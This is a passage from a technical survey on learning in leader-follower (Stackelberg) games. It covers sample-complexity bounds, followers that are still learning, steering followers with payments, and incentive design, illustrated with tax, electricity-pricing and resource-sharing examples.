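The application is electricity pricing. Households with solar panels and batteries buy less from the grid, which leaves poorer households to pay more of its fixed costs. The simulated grid has three nodes, each with 3,000 ordinary consumers on an income of $15,000. The nodes also have 1,000, 500 and 300 households with their own solar power, on incomes of $25,000, $45,000 and $65,000 respectively. The leader is a utility that sets a charge per unit of electricity and a fixed charge for each group. It tries to even out the share of income that households spend on electricity. At each node, an aggregator learns when to charge and discharge the batteries.

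The utility changed its prices every three days, and the aggregators updated their policies every three hours. Over 100 simulated days, repeated with five random seeds, wholesale prices became less volatile than without learning. The utility learned to set higher fixed charges for richer groups. Both sides learned with neural networks, to which the convergence theorem doesn't apply. He et al. don't compare the tariff with the best one the utility could have committed to. The test therefore shows that the learned prices are stable and move in the intended direction, but not how much the utility lost by treating the households' behaviour as given.

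## Bounds on how much data the leader needs

Value iteration and most of the gradient and penalty methods take the followers' rewards as an input. A government choosing a tax rate doesn't know those rewards. It can try a rate and observe the result, but each observation is noisy and trying every option takes time. Bai and colleagues worked out how many observations a leader needs to commit to a nearly optimal choice, and found a kind of error that more data may not remove.

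### Three games with noisy rewards

In a **bandit game**, the leader has A actions and the follower has B. The leader plays a, the follower sees it and plays b, and each player receives a random reward between 0 and 1. The average rewards are μ_L(a, b) for the leader and μ_F(a, b) for the follower. In the taxation example, a is the tax rate and b is how much the citizen works.

The learner doesn't know these averages. It controls both players, as a designer can in a simulation, so it can pick any pair (a, b) and observe one sample of each player's reward.

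In a **bandit-RL game**, each leader action determines the follower's MDP. For example, a tax rate might stay fixed while a citizen decides each year whether to work, train or retire. In a **linear bandit game**, the average rewards are linear in d known features of the pair (a, b), so sampling some pairs also gives information about others.

Under pessimistic tie-breaking, the value of a leader action is

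φ₀(a) = the lowest μ_L(a, b) among the follower's best responses to a,

and the leader wants the action with the highest φ₀.

### A near-tie that no fixed sample size can settle

Bai and colleagues show that this can be impossible by constructing two games that differ only in what the follower prefers after one leader action. In tax terms, the government chooses a high or low rate, and the citizen chooses full-time or part-time work. Each cell gives the government's average reward, then the citizen's.

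| | Full-time | Part-time |
|---|---|---|
| **High rate, game 1** | 1, (1 + δ)/2 | 0, (1 − δ)/2 |
| **High rate, game 2** | 1, (1 − δ)/2 | 0, (1 + δ)/2 |
| **Low rate, both games** | ½, 1 | ½, 1 |

In game 1, the citizen works full-time under the high rate, so the government should choose it and receive 1. In game 2, the citizen works part-time under the high rate, so the government should choose the low rate and receive ½. Choosing the wrong rate lowers the government's payoff by ½ in either game.

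The learner can tell the two games apart only by the citizen's average reward under the high rate, which differs by δ between them. For n samples, Bai and colleagues set δ = 1/√(13.5n). With n = 10,000, δ is about 0.0027, so the average rewards are about 0.501 and 0.499. The samples from the two games are then so similar that any algorithm chooses the wrong rate with probability at least 1/3 in one of the games. No sample size is large enough for every pair of games, because for every n there is a pair with a small enough δ.

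An error of δ about the citizen's reward can lower the government's payoff by ½, even though it would barely lower the citizen's. According to *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, small learning errors can also greatly lower the principal's payoff with contracts, because that payoff is discontinuous.

If the game stays fixed while the data grow, the learner eventually estimates the rewards precisely enough to rank any two actions whose true rewards differ. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that learning fails in any particular game, but the learner can't determine in advance how much data it will need.

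### Measuring the gap

Since no algorithm can guarantee a value close to the best φ₀, Bai and colleagues compare the leader's result with a more cautious target. Let φ_ε(a) be the leader's lowest average reward when the follower may choose any action within ε of its best. The gap is

gap_ε = max φ₀(a) − max φ_ε(a),

where each maximum is over the leader's actions. It is the value the leader gives up by preparing for a follower that may be wrong by ε. In game 1, the gap is ½ when ε is at least δ and zero when ε is smaller.

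The gap is zero if, at the leader's best action, the follower's best response beats its second-best by more than ε. In a zero-sum game the gap is always zero, because the follower's best response to any leader action is already the worst one for the leader. If both players have the same rewards, the gap is at most ε.

Incentive design falls between these two cases, and a good incentive often leaves the follower close to indifferent. A leader that can pay for individual follower actions can avoid most of the gap by adding slightly more than ε to the payment that leaves the follower indifferent. With a cost weight of w, the gap is then at most wε. In the two-by-two game with w = 0.25 and ε = 0.1, the leader pays just over 0.8 instead of just over 0.7, and its objective falls from about 0.725 to about 0.70. The gap could still be large if the largest available payment is only just above the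 one that leaves the follower indifferent.

### The algorithm and its guarantee

The algorithm for bandit games has three steps.

1. Sample every pair (a, b) equally often and average each player's rewards.
2. For each a, list every follower action whose estimated reward is within 3ε/4 of the highest.
3. For each a, find the leader's lowest estimated reward on that list, and choose the a for which it is highest.

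Step 1 uses enough samples to bring every average within ε/8 of its true value, with high probability. When the learner compares two follower actions, its error is therefore at most ε/4. So the list contains every action that is truly within ε/2 of the best, and none that is more than ε below it. The leader's value is then at least

max φ₀(a) − gap_ε − ε.

This guarantee also holds against a follower that falls short of its best response by up to ε/2.

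In the tax example, when δ is small, both work choices are on the list for the high rate. The worst case for that rate is 0, so the government chooses the low rate, which guarantees ½ in either game. Bai and colleagues also give a version for optimistic tie-breaking, which uses the highest reward on each list. That version would choose the high rate and receive 1 in game 1 but 0 in game 2. A government that must avoid losing its revenue should prefer the pessimistic version, whichever way it expects ties to break.

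#### How many samples

Ignoring logarithmic factors, the algorithm needs on the order of AB/ε² samples. With 10 tax rates, 10 labour choices and ε = 0.1, this is 10,000. With constants included, applying Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on the error of an average) to step 1 gives about 29,000 samples per pair for 95% confidence, or 2.9 million in total. At ε = 0.05, the total is four times as large.

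Bai and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on AB/ε² by more than logarithmic factors. In their construction, the follower is indifferent between all its actions except under one tax rate, where one labour choice is better for it by 2ε and another by 1.25ε. The learner must find that rate among AB pairs, and it takes about 1/ε² samples to detect a difference of this size in any one pair. The upper and lower bounds match in how they grow, but not in their constants. With the constant from the proof, the lower bound for the 10-by-10 example rules out success with only 11 samples, which was already clear because there are 100 pairs to check.

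The leader can also commit to a mixture over its actions. This takes no additional data, because the average reward of a mixture can be computed from the average rewards of the pure actions. Mixing makes the gap small in the two-by-two game, about 0.023 at ε = 0.1, because the leader can move away from the tie. Mixing doesn't help in the tax example, where no mixture makes the citizen's preference any clearer. Bai and colleagues know of no polynomial-time method for finding the best mixture in the pessimistic version, but the optimistic version can be solved using only linear programs.

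### Followers who plan ahead and leaders with many options

For a bandit-RL game, the learner takes each leader action in turn and has the follower explore the resulting MDP. The exploration is reward-free, meaning it collects data good enough to evaluate many policies under more than one reward function. The learner needs this data because it must know what the leader would receive from every policy that is nearly optimal for the follower.

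There can be too many such policies to list, so the algorithm describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state at each step. Both players' returns are linear in these frequencies. One linear program therefore finds the leader's lowest return among all policies that come within 3ε/4 of the follower's best estimated return.

With H steps and S states, the number of episodes is, apart from logarithmic factors, of order

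H⁵S²AB/ε² + H⁷S⁴AB/ε.

The first term dominates when ε is small, and the theorem covers only values of ε up to a constant times 1/(H²S²). For a citizen with five steps and five states, this limit is 0.0016 if the constant is 1. At that limit, with 10 tax rates and 10 actions, each term is about 3 trillion. At ε = 0.1, which may be outside the theorem's range, the first term is about 780 million and the second is about 49 billion. The dependence on A and B can't be improved, but Bai and colleagues expect that the dependence on H might be improved, and they leave open what the best dependence on S is. The bound shows that the problem can be solved with a polynomial amount of data, but a designer couldn't use it to plan an experiment.

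Having many possible incentives is a problem even when the follower acts only once. Yang and colleagues' simulated economy has seven income brackets. If each bracket could have one of ten tax rates, there would be 10 million tax schedules. With 10 labour choices and ε = 0.1, AB/ε² would be 10 billion.

In the linear bandit game, the leader needs on the order of d²/ε² samples, whatever the sizes of A and B. The algorithm samples only a small core set of action pairs, chosen so that their features represent all the others well, and fits both players' rewards by weighted least squares. With 20 features and ε = 0.1, this is on the order of 40,000 samples, spread over at most about 104 pairs. The lower bound is d/ε², so the best possible method might need 20 times fewer in this example. The computing time still grows with A and B, because the algorithm goes through all the pairs to choose the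 core set and the final action. The saving also depends on the rewards being linear in the features, so a sudden drop in work above some tax rate would need its own feature.

### Why finding a Nash equilibrium doesn't help

A bandit game is also a two-step Markov game in which the leader moves first and the follower second. The leader's best action, together with a follower policy that always best-responds, is a Nash equilibrium of that game. Existing algorithms can learn Nash equilibria of Markov games without the gap. However, such a game can have several Nash equilibria, and these algorithms don't guarantee which one they will return.

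For example, suppose a low tax rate gives the government 0.3 and the citizen 0.7. Under a high rate, the government gets 0.6 and the citizen 0.4 if the citizen works, but the government gets 0 and the citizen 0.1 if the citizen refuses. The government's best commitment is the high rate, because the citizen will work. But in another Nash equilibrium, the citizen's policy is to refuse to work under a high rate, so the government sets a low one. Neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone, because the government would get 0 under a high rate and the citizen never has to carry out the threat. A learner that returns this equilibrium gives the government 0.3 instead of 0.6.

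### Leaders who see responses but not rewards

Real followers don't report their rewards, but a leader can often see their actions. If followers best-respond exactly, their actions can be more informative than noisy reward samples. In the tax example, no fixed number of such samples can settle whether the citizen would work full-time at the high rate, but the government could find out by setting that rate once and observing what the citizen does.

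*Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026) studies a leader whose follower can change from round to round. In each round, the leader commits to a mixture over its actions, and one of K follower types is then drawn at random. The follower best-responds to that round's commitment, breaking ties in the leader's favour. The leader knows neither the types' payoffs nor how common each type is. Its performance is again measured by regret.

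#### When actions alone aren't enough

Bollini and colleagues prove that if the leader sees only the follower's action, the worst-case regret is exponential in the number of bits needed to write down the followers' payoffs. With b bits, the regret in some games is of order 2^(2b) after a number of rounds of the same order, even though these games have only a constant number of actions and types. For 32-bit payoffs, this is 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

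Learning is difficult because different types can hide each other's behaviour. Suppose the leader plays its first action with probability p, two types are equally common, and the leader earns 1 from the follower's action 3 and nothing from actions 1 and 2. As p rises, the first type switches from action 1 to action 3 and then to action 2. The second type switches from 2 to 3 to 1 at the same values of p. If they play action 3 only on an interval of width 0.001, the leader sees an even mix of actions 1 and 2 everywhere else. It can't tell whether to raise or lower p, so it has to search for the interval, which takes about 500 rounds on average.

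If the leader also learns the follower's type after each round, it can see whether that type has already switched. Each observation then halves the range, and about ten rounds are enough. A tax authority might have this kind of information if it knew each taxpayer's occupation and people in the same occupation had the same preferences.

The lower bound depends on the good commitments occupying a very small part of the commitment space. A designer whose best incentive works over a wide range doesn't have to search for such a small region. The theorem also doesn't rule out learning over a much longer horizon when payoff precision is fixed.

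#### Learning when types are visible

Bollini and colleagues' algorithm for this easier case works in epochs, with an accuracy ε that halves each time. In each epoch it

1. observes about 1/ε² followers to estimate how common each type is,
2. learns where the responses of each sufficiently common type change, and
3. discards commitments that are clearly worse than the best by more than about Kε.

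The algorithm ignores rare types because waiting for them to appear would take too long and they barely affect the leader's average payoff. Later epochs are longer, but they use only commitments that survived the earlier ones. For a fixed number of leader actions, the regret therefore grows as √T over T rounds, up to logarithmic factors. Zhong and colleagues' bound for myopic followers grows at the same rate. The regret can grow exponentially with the number of leader actions, and earlier work shows that this is unavoidable even with one type.

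#### Several followers

*Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Personnat, Lin and colleagues, 2025) considers a leader with A actions and n followers, each with K possible types and B actions. It assumes that the leader knows each type's payoffs but not how common the types are, so the leader can work out in advance how every type would respond to every commitment. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors.

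| What the leader sees | Upper bound on regret |
|---|---|
| Types, drawn independently | √(min{A, nK} · T) |
| Types, possibly correlated | √(min{A, Kⁿ} · T) |
| Actions only | min{√(nᴬKᴬB²ᴬA), Kⁿ} · √T |

No algorithm can do better than √(min{A, nK} · T) in any of the three cases, so the first bound is nearly tight.

The leader needs to estimate only the average payoff of each commitment, not the probability of every combination of follower types. With 100 followers who each have three possible types, there are 3¹⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to estimate, but a modest sample is enough to estimate the average payoffs of all commitments at once. With n followers, K types per follower, A leader actions and B actions per follower, the set of commitments divides into at most about nᴬKᴬB²ᴬ regions. Within each region, no type changes its response and the leader's payoff is linear. The number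 of samples needed depends on the logarithm of the number of regions, so the leader can play whichever commitment would have done best so far. With two leader actions, the bound on its total loss after 10,000 rounds is about 141, an average of 0.014 per round.

A leader that sees only actions has to learn about each region separately. Personnat and colleagues treat the regions as arms in a bandit problem and try the one with the highest plausible payoff. The bound still grows as √T because the leader knows where the regions are, unlike in the setting of Bollini and colleagues' lower bound. But with the same 100 followers, two actions per follower and two leader actions, the bound falls below the trivial bound of T only after about 2.9 million rounds. With five leader actions, this takes about 12 quadrillion rounds.

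Neither paper covers followers who affect one another. In Personnat and colleagues' model, a follower's payoff depends only on its own action and type and on what the leader does, so the model doesn't fit drivers who slow each other down.

### Learning through payments

A leader that can pay its followers can also learn their preferences from which payments they accept. In the two-by-two game, suppose the leader commits to action 2 and offers the follower a payment for also playing 2. The follower refuses 0.5 and accepts 0.75, so the smallest payment it will accept lies between them. This payment equals the difference between the follower's rewards for its two actions. Seven offers are enough to locate it to within 0.01 if the follower best-responds to each. Estimating the difference to the same accuracy from noisy rewards would take on the order of 10,000 samples.

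*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) shows that a designer can efficiently learn several agents' payoffs by combining payments with signals that recommend actions. Its lower bound on the number of rounds grows only with log(1/ε), as in the search above. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) extends the idea to games with private information. The designer varies one player's payment for one action while paying the other players to follow prescribed strategies.

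*Stackelberg Learning with Outcome-based Payment* studies a Markov game in which the leader commits to a policy and to payments that depend on outcomes. When both players have the same rewards, learning can require an impractical amount of data without payments but is efficient with them.

A leader may have to pay a follower even when the follower already shares its goal. Suppose the follower can take a safe option worth 0.1 to both players or start a project worth 1 to both. The project succeeds only if the leader chooses the right one of two actions at each of 20 steps. The follower knows the right actions and sees the leader's policy, but can't tell the leader what is wrong with it. If the policy contains any mistake, the follower takes the safe option, and the leader learns only that this policy, one of about a million, is wrong. If the leader pays the follower 0.11 for starting, the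 follower starts the project, which stops at the first mistake. The leader corrects that step and tries again, so it needs at most 20 corrections.

Bai and colleagues' central learner wouldn't have this problem, because it could make the follower start the project. We can therefore infer little about a leader whose follower decides for itself from their bound for bandit games, where a shared reward keeps the gap below ε.

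When rewards differ, the same work on outcome-based payments finds that planning is computationally intractable, so even a leader that knew the whole game might not be able to compute the best policy and payments. For a related sequential problem, Gan et al. (2025), in *Stochastic Principal-Agent Problems*, compute an approximately optimal policy, which may depend on the full history, in time polynomial in 1/ε. When the transition probabilities are unknown, both players' regret over T episodes grows as T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. Halving the average regret then takes about eight times as many episodes, compared with four times as many if regret grew as √T.

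### Continuous incentives and separate learners

Most of these bounds depend on the number of leader actions, but a tax rate or payment can take any value in a range. A designer can round it to a grid, and the leader loses little if it can always round a payment up. Rounding can fail when a commitment works only on a narrow interval, as in the example with two hidden types, because the grid may miss that interval. The linear and Bayesian results also assume a finite set of leader actions, although the Bayesian ones allow any mixture over them.

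The other common assumption is a central learner. When the players learn separately, how much data the leader needs depends on what the follower knows. In *Online Learning in Stackelberg Games with an Omniscient Follower*, the players share a reward that only the follower knows, and the amount of data the leader needs depends on the structure of that reward.

A follower who knows the leader's rewards may also mislead the leader. *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2024) gives an example in which the follower acts so that the leader learns to prefer a different action. The follower then gets a reward of 1, compared with 0.1 in the Stackelberg equilibrium. The follower needs information about the leader's rewards to do this, so a designer has a reason to keep its objective private while learning.

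The bounds based on observed responses also change if the follower learns from past rounds instead of best-responding. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) cites games in which the leader needs exponentially many rounds to find the best commitment against one common class of learning algorithms.

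## Guarantees against followers that are still learning

A follower that learns by trial and error may take a long time to settle on a best response, and it may never settle if the leader keeps changing the incentive. Until it settles, its behaviour depends on the leader's past actions as well as the current commitment. A leader that knows the follower's payoffs can sometimes exploit this delay, but the delay makes the payoffs harder to infer for a leader that doesn't know them.

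### No-regret and mean-based followers

A follower's regret is how much more reward it would have received by playing the best single action in every round so far, with the leader's actions unchanged. A **no-regret** follower uses an algorithm whose regret per round goes to zero, whatever the leader does. Typical algorithms keep total regret after T rounds to at most order √T.

No-regret learning is a weaker requirement than best-responding, but a leader that knows the game can still get close to its Stackelberg value, the payoff from its best commitment. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) prove this in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* for games where no follower action is weakly dominated, meaning that no mixture of the other actions is at least as good against everything the leader can do. The leader repeats a mixture slightly away from the one that makes the follower indifferent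 between its actions. In the two-by-two game, if the leader plays action 1 half the time, the follower loses 0.05 in each round it plays action 2. A follower with a total regret of at most 100 over 10,000 rounds can therefore play action 2 in at most 2,000 rounds. Each of those rounds lowers the leader's payoff by 0.10, so the leader still averages at least 0.63, and its average approaches 0.65 as the game gets longer.

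The leader usually does worse if it also runs a learning algorithm. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) considers two players who both use algorithms with no swap regret, a stronger guarantee explained below. In almost every game without a pure Nash equilibrium, at least one player would gain substantially by switching to its best commitment. In the two-by-two game, the leader would earn 0.62 by learning and 0.66 by committing.

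The guarantee weakens when there is more than one follower. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example in which a leader facing two no-regret followers gets less than its Stackelberg value. The leader can guarantee only a version of that value based on correlated equilibria, in which the followers' actions may depend on one another.

A **mean-based** follower rarely plays an action that has done much worse than another so far. If an action's total payoff is more than γT behind another's, the follower plays it with probability at most γ, where γ goes to zero as T grows. Many common no-regret algorithms are mean-based, including multiplicative weights, which gives each action a weight that grows exponentially with its total past payoff.

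### Earning more than the Stackelberg value

Deng and colleagues show that a leader can exploit a mean-based follower's memory. The game below is from their paper, with 0.1 in place of a number that shrinks as T grows. Each cell gives the leader's payoff, then the follower's.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. If the leader plays Bottom more than half the time, the follower responds with Mid and the leader gets −2. If the leader plays Bottom half the time or less, no follower response gives the leader more than 0.

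Now suppose that the follower always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far, and the leader plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500.

| Rounds | Leader plays | Follower plays | Follower's totals at the end (Left, Mid, Right) | Leader gets per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 50, −500, 0 | 0 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0, −450, 0 | 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | −450, 0, 0 | 2 |

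The leader averages 0.9. During the last 450 rounds Mid would be the follower's best response, but its record from the first half is so bad that the follower avoids it until the end.

The follower has no regret here because it earns 0 in total and no fixed action would have earned more. But it would have gained 450 by playing Mid whenever it played Right. A **no-swap-regret** algorithm rules out missed gains like this, because it also compares the follower's payoff with what it would have earned by replacing every use of one action with another. Deng and colleagues prove that a leader can't average more than the Stackelberg value in the long run against such a follower. The same holds for any no-regret follower if the game is constant-sum or if the follower has only two actions.

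In the two-by-two game, the leader averaged 0.85 by alternating its actions against a follower that always responded to the previous action. That follower averaged 0.2, when it could have averaged 0.55 by always playing action 1. It was therefore not a no-regret learner, so the leader's result isn't a counterexample.

Brown and colleagues give an upper limit on what any leader can earn against a no-regret follower. The limit is the optimal value of a linear program over joint distributions of actions in which the follower wouldn't gain by switching to a fixed action. In the game above, it is about 1.05 per round. Some no-regret algorithm lets the leader reach the limit in every game, but in some games no mean-based algorithm does.

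A leader can therefore guarantee close to the Stackelberg value against one no-regret follower, but the best plan may earn much more. That plan is hard to compute. Deng and colleagues show that the leader only needs to track the follower's total payoff for each action and choose a path for these totals. They left open how to find the best path, and *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (2024) restated the question of whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists.

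*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for general games can always bring the leader within a fixed loss per round of the best plan, even if the leader knows both players' payoffs and the follower's exact algorithm. The result covers a broad class of mean-based followers. It holds even if the leader can randomise and is compared only with the best plan that doesn't. The proof uses games in which the leader must first "activate" options and later "harvest" them, much as it plays Top before Bottom in the example above. Choosing which options to activate is as hard as finding a large set of points in a network with no two connected. Zero-sum games are easier, because a leader that responds optimally to the follower's current mixture in each round falls short of the best plan by at most the follower's regret.

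### When the leader doesn't know the follower's payoffs

The leader needs to know the follower's payoffs even to find its best commitment. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) proves that a leader can't always learn enough about those payoffs from a no-regret follower. The proof constructs two games that differ only in the follower's payoffs. Whatever method the leader uses, some no-regret follower keeps the leader below its Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per round in one of the two games.

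More information about the follower's algorithm can help the leader. Zhang and colleagues show that the leader can reach the Stackelberg value in the long run if it can estimate the payoffs using only a vanishing share of the rounds. It then commits to a mixed strategy safely inside the region where the follower prefers the intended action. They show that such estimates are possible when the follower has two actions and always adjusts its strategy in a direction that raises its payoff, and when the follower uses a particular gradient method with known settings.

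#### Followers that forget slowly

Earlier methods find the best commitment by querying the follower's response to a series of mixed strategies. Brown and colleagues show how to make these queries to a learning follower, but Q queries may take a number of rounds exponential in Q. They state this result for any no-regret follower, which seems to conflict with the impossibility result. However, Zhang and colleagues describe Brown and colleagues' work as covering narrower classes, such as followers whose regret stays low throughout and not only at the end.

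The growth is exponential because a mean-based follower responds to the leader's average play over all past rounds, which takes longer to change as the game goes on. Suppose the leader has played action 1 in a quarter of the first 100 rounds and wants to see how the follower responds to three quarters. It must play action 1 for the next 200 rounds. Returning to a quarter then takes 600 rounds without action 1. Each switch triples the length of the game, so ten switches take it to 5.9 million rounds.

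Brown and colleagues prove that in one game with M actions, a leader needs a number of rounds exponential in M to learn its best commitment from a mean-based follower, but only polynomial in M if the follower has no swap regret. The number is also polynomial in Q for followers with no **adaptive regret**, which keep their regret low over every stretch of rounds and so have to react when the leader changes its behaviour. Online gradient descent has this property.

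#### Settling for a local equilibrium

Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang (2025), in *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent*, avoid large switches by looking for a local equilibrium. This is a mixed strategy from which the leader can't gain more than εδ by moving a distance of at most δ, taking the follower's response into account.

The leader's average play is the current point of the search. While the follower's response stays the same, the leader's payoff is linear, so the leader moves the average in the best direction. When the response changes, the leader locates the border by binary search, then looks for neighbouring regions with higher payoffs. Because some regions may be too thin to find by trying random directions, the algorithm restricts each new search to the borders it has already found, which reduces the number of dimensions.

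The number of rounds is polynomial in the size of the game but exponential in 1/(εδ). Roughly, a step in round t moves the average by 1/t and improves the leader's payoff by εδ/t. Over T rounds, these gains add up to about εδ log T. Since payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the search must end by about T = e^(1/(εδ)). At ε = δ = 0.2, this is about 72 billion rounds, before the polynomial factor. The guarantee also requires the regions to be well separated. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that this is likely if small random noise affects the follower's payoffs.

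They also prove a lower bound of e^(C/ε) rounds, for some constant C, in games where the number of actions grows as ε shrinks. In their construction, the only local equilibrium lies at the end of a path through about 1/ε small regions, and the leader has to move its average along the whole path. The method is therefore practical for large games only at coarse precision. A local equilibrium may also be much worse than the global one. In security games, where a defender spreads limited resources over possible targets, the two give the leader the same payoff.

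### Steering followers with payments

A leader that can pay followers can change their game directly. *Steering no-regret learners to a desired equilibrium* (2024) introduced the problem of guiding several no-regret followers to a chosen outcome when the leader knows the game. According to *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, the leader promises a follower a large payment for doing its part when others don't, but owes little if everyone complies.

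For example, two factories each choose whether to join a recycling scheme. Each gets 3 if both join, a factory that joins alone gets 0, and one that stays out always gets 1. Both joining and both staying out are equilibria. If the leader promises 2 to any factory that joins alone, joining is better by at least 1 whatever the other does. A factory with regret of at most C√T over T rounds can therefore stay out in at most C√T of them, and the leader pays at most 4C√T in total. With C = 1, this is at most 400 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.04 per round, and the bound per round keeps falling as T grows.

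The payments can shrink to zero only because the target is already an equilibrium. By contrast, in the two-by-two game with the leader committed to action 2, the follower needs a payment of 0.7 in every round to keep playing action 2.

*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* therefore subtracts payments from the leader's utility and drops the assumption that the leader knows the followers' payoffs. Its benchmark F* is the leader's best result in a correlated equilibrium with payments. There, the leader privately recommends an action to each follower and promises payments, and no follower gains by disobeying. Against some no-regret followers, no leader can beat F* by more than order 1/√T per round over T rounds. A leader that starts without knowing the payoffs can come within order T^(−1/4) of F*, so halving the gap takes 16 times as many rounds.

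This slow rate comes from a trade-off in the size of the payments. The leader adds a bonus ρ for obeying its recommendation, so a follower with regret of order √T disobeys in at most about √T/ρ rounds. Raising ρ reduces disobedience but increases the leader's payments, and the two losses balance when ρ is of order T^(−1/4). The method also requires that payments depend on everyone's actions and recommendations, and that each follower's regret is at most C√T for each recommendation it receives.

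#### Learning payoffs by paying

The leader has to learn the followers' payoffs before it can steer their behaviour. Searching for the smallest payment that a follower accepts works if the follower best-responds to each offer. The search can fail with a no-regret follower because earlier payments still affect its behaviour. A follower that has already earned K more than any fixed action would have earned can play anything for the next K rounds without breaking its no-regret guarantee.

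The algorithm for one follower instead adjusts its payments in every round. It starts by offering 1 for each of the follower's m actions. After each round it lowers the payments for actions the follower plays often and raises the others, so that they always add up to m:

p ← Proj[ p − ηx ],

where x is the follower's mixed strategy, η is the step size and the projection keeps each payment between 0 and 2. In effect, the two play a zero-sum game in which the leader tries to minimise the follower's payoff including payments. At the equilibrium all actions are equally attractive. The average payments therefore reveal the differences between the follower's payoffs, which are all that its behaviour can reveal.

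In the two-by-two game with the leader committed to action 2, the average payments approach 0.65 for action 1 and 1.35 for action 2, a difference of 0.7. Reaching accuracy ε takes on the order of (m³ + C²m²)/ε² rounds. With m = 2, C = 1 and ε = 0.01, this is 120,000 rounds, ignoring constant factors, and the leader pays about 1 per round.

With several followers, the leader learns one follower's payoffs at a time. It tells the others which actions to play and pays them 2 for doing so. A separate signal marks the rounds in which the leader is studying a follower's own payoffs, so that the follower's earlier experience doesn't distort the results. The number of rounds is polynomial in C and M, divided by ε², where M is the number of combinations of actions and grows exponentially with the number of followers. For ten followers with two actions each, C = 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 25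 trillion rounds, ignoring constant factors. In the worst case, the total payment is of the same order as the number of rounds, up to a factor of the number of followers. Any method needs at least C²/(4ε²) rounds, so the dependence on 1/ε² is unavoidable.

#### Steering a large population

*Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (Widmer, Huang and He, 2025) avoids this growth by using a mean-field model. The leader doesn't know the transition probabilities or the followers' own rewards. In each round it observes the population's distribution over states and actions, and the path of one randomly chosen follower. It aims to maximise a utility that changes smoothly with this distribution. The followers must have no adaptive regret, and the transition probabilities can't depend on the population, so crowding on a road can lower followers' rewards but can't slow them down.

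To steer the population towards a target policy, the leader pays followers according to how the population's choices differ from that policy in each state. The leader can calculate these payments without knowing the transition probabilities. A follower's gain from switching to the target policy equals a sum of squared differences between the population's choices and the target's, so the incentive shrinks as the population approaches the target.

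The leader chooses its target optimistically, assuming the most favourable transition probabilities consistent with its data. It changes the target only when the data for some step, state and action have doubled, so the followers have time to adapt.

If the followers have no rewards of their own and learn by gradient descent, the leader's total loss of utility and its total payment per follower both grow as T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors. Regret of order √T limits the sum of the squared differences, but the loss and the payments depend on the differences themselves, whose sum can be of order T^(3/4). If the followers played an equilibrium of the current incentives in every round, the bound would be of order √T.

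When followers have their own rewards, the leader estimates them and offsets them. The utility loss still grows as T^(3/4) for several common classes of reward function. The payment also grows at this rate, but only after subtracting a baseline, which is the amount needed to raise every reward to the highest possible one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the target earns a follower 0.4 per step, the leader pays a baseline of 0.6 at every step, even if the target is already an equilibrium. Widmer and colleagues acknowledge that other schemes may be cheaper.

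### Adapting incentives when preferences are unknown

A regulator that sets charges on continuous quantities can sometimes improve those charges without learning all the followers' preferences. Vasileiou and colleagues cite two such approaches. One is a two-timescale scheme by Maheshwari and colleagues, which assumes that the regulator can observe the harm each follower's action does to the others (the externality). The regulator slowly moves each charge towards the observed harm while the followers adapt faster.

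The example of the two firms that share a well shows why this can work. With no charge, each firm pumps 1.2 units, and an extra unit costs the other firm 0.6. If the leader resets the charge to the observed harm each time the firms settle, the charge goes from 0 to 0.6, then 0.48, then 0.504, and converges to the correct value of 0.5. A two-timescale leader takes smaller steps, so the firms only have to stay near equilibrium, without reaching it every round.

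The other approach is a social-gradient method from 2026, which doesn't need to estimate preferences when the leader's objective depends only on the followers' actions. Suppose the leader wants the two firms to pump 2 units in total. It could raise the charge per unit whenever the total is above 2 and lower it whenever the total is below, and the charge would again arrive at 0.5. The leader only has to know that higher charges reduce pumping. If the firms respond slowly, the charge must also change slowly or it will overshoot.

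#### Probing and exploiting

Vasileiou and colleagues' own method learns the followers' preferences. It uses the affine charges from their lemma, so the leader must find only one number per follower, the charge pᵢ per unit of action. They assume that each follower's marginal cost is a polynomial in all the followers' actions, with unknown coefficients. With ten followers and degree-two polynomials, each follower has 66 coefficients.

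When no follower is at the limit of its range, each follower's marginal cost plus its charge is zero at equilibrium. Every such round therefore gives the leader a linear equation in the coefficients, which it estimates by least squares. It ignores rounds in which a follower is at a limit. Then, in each round, it does one of two things:

- **Probe**: If the data so far contain too little information, it draws random charges, observes the response and updates its estimates.
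- **Exploit**: Otherwise, it sets the charges that would produce the target if the estimates were correct.

The information required after t rounds is t^a log t, where the leader picks a between ½ and 1. The number of probing rounds grows at the same rate. Ignoring constant factors, a = ½ gives about 900 probing rounds in the first 10,000 rounds and 14,000 in the first million.

The squared estimation error then falls as t^(−0.5), so the error falls only as t^(−0.25). With probability 1, the regret grows as t^0.5 log t. This regret sums the squared differences between the social cost and its minimum, so it isn't directly comparable with the other regret bounds of order √T. If the differences are not squared, the bound implies that the regret grows at most about as fast as t^0.75. If the social cost is also smooth near its minimum, small errors in the charges have less effect on it, and the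 growth should be close to t^0.5.

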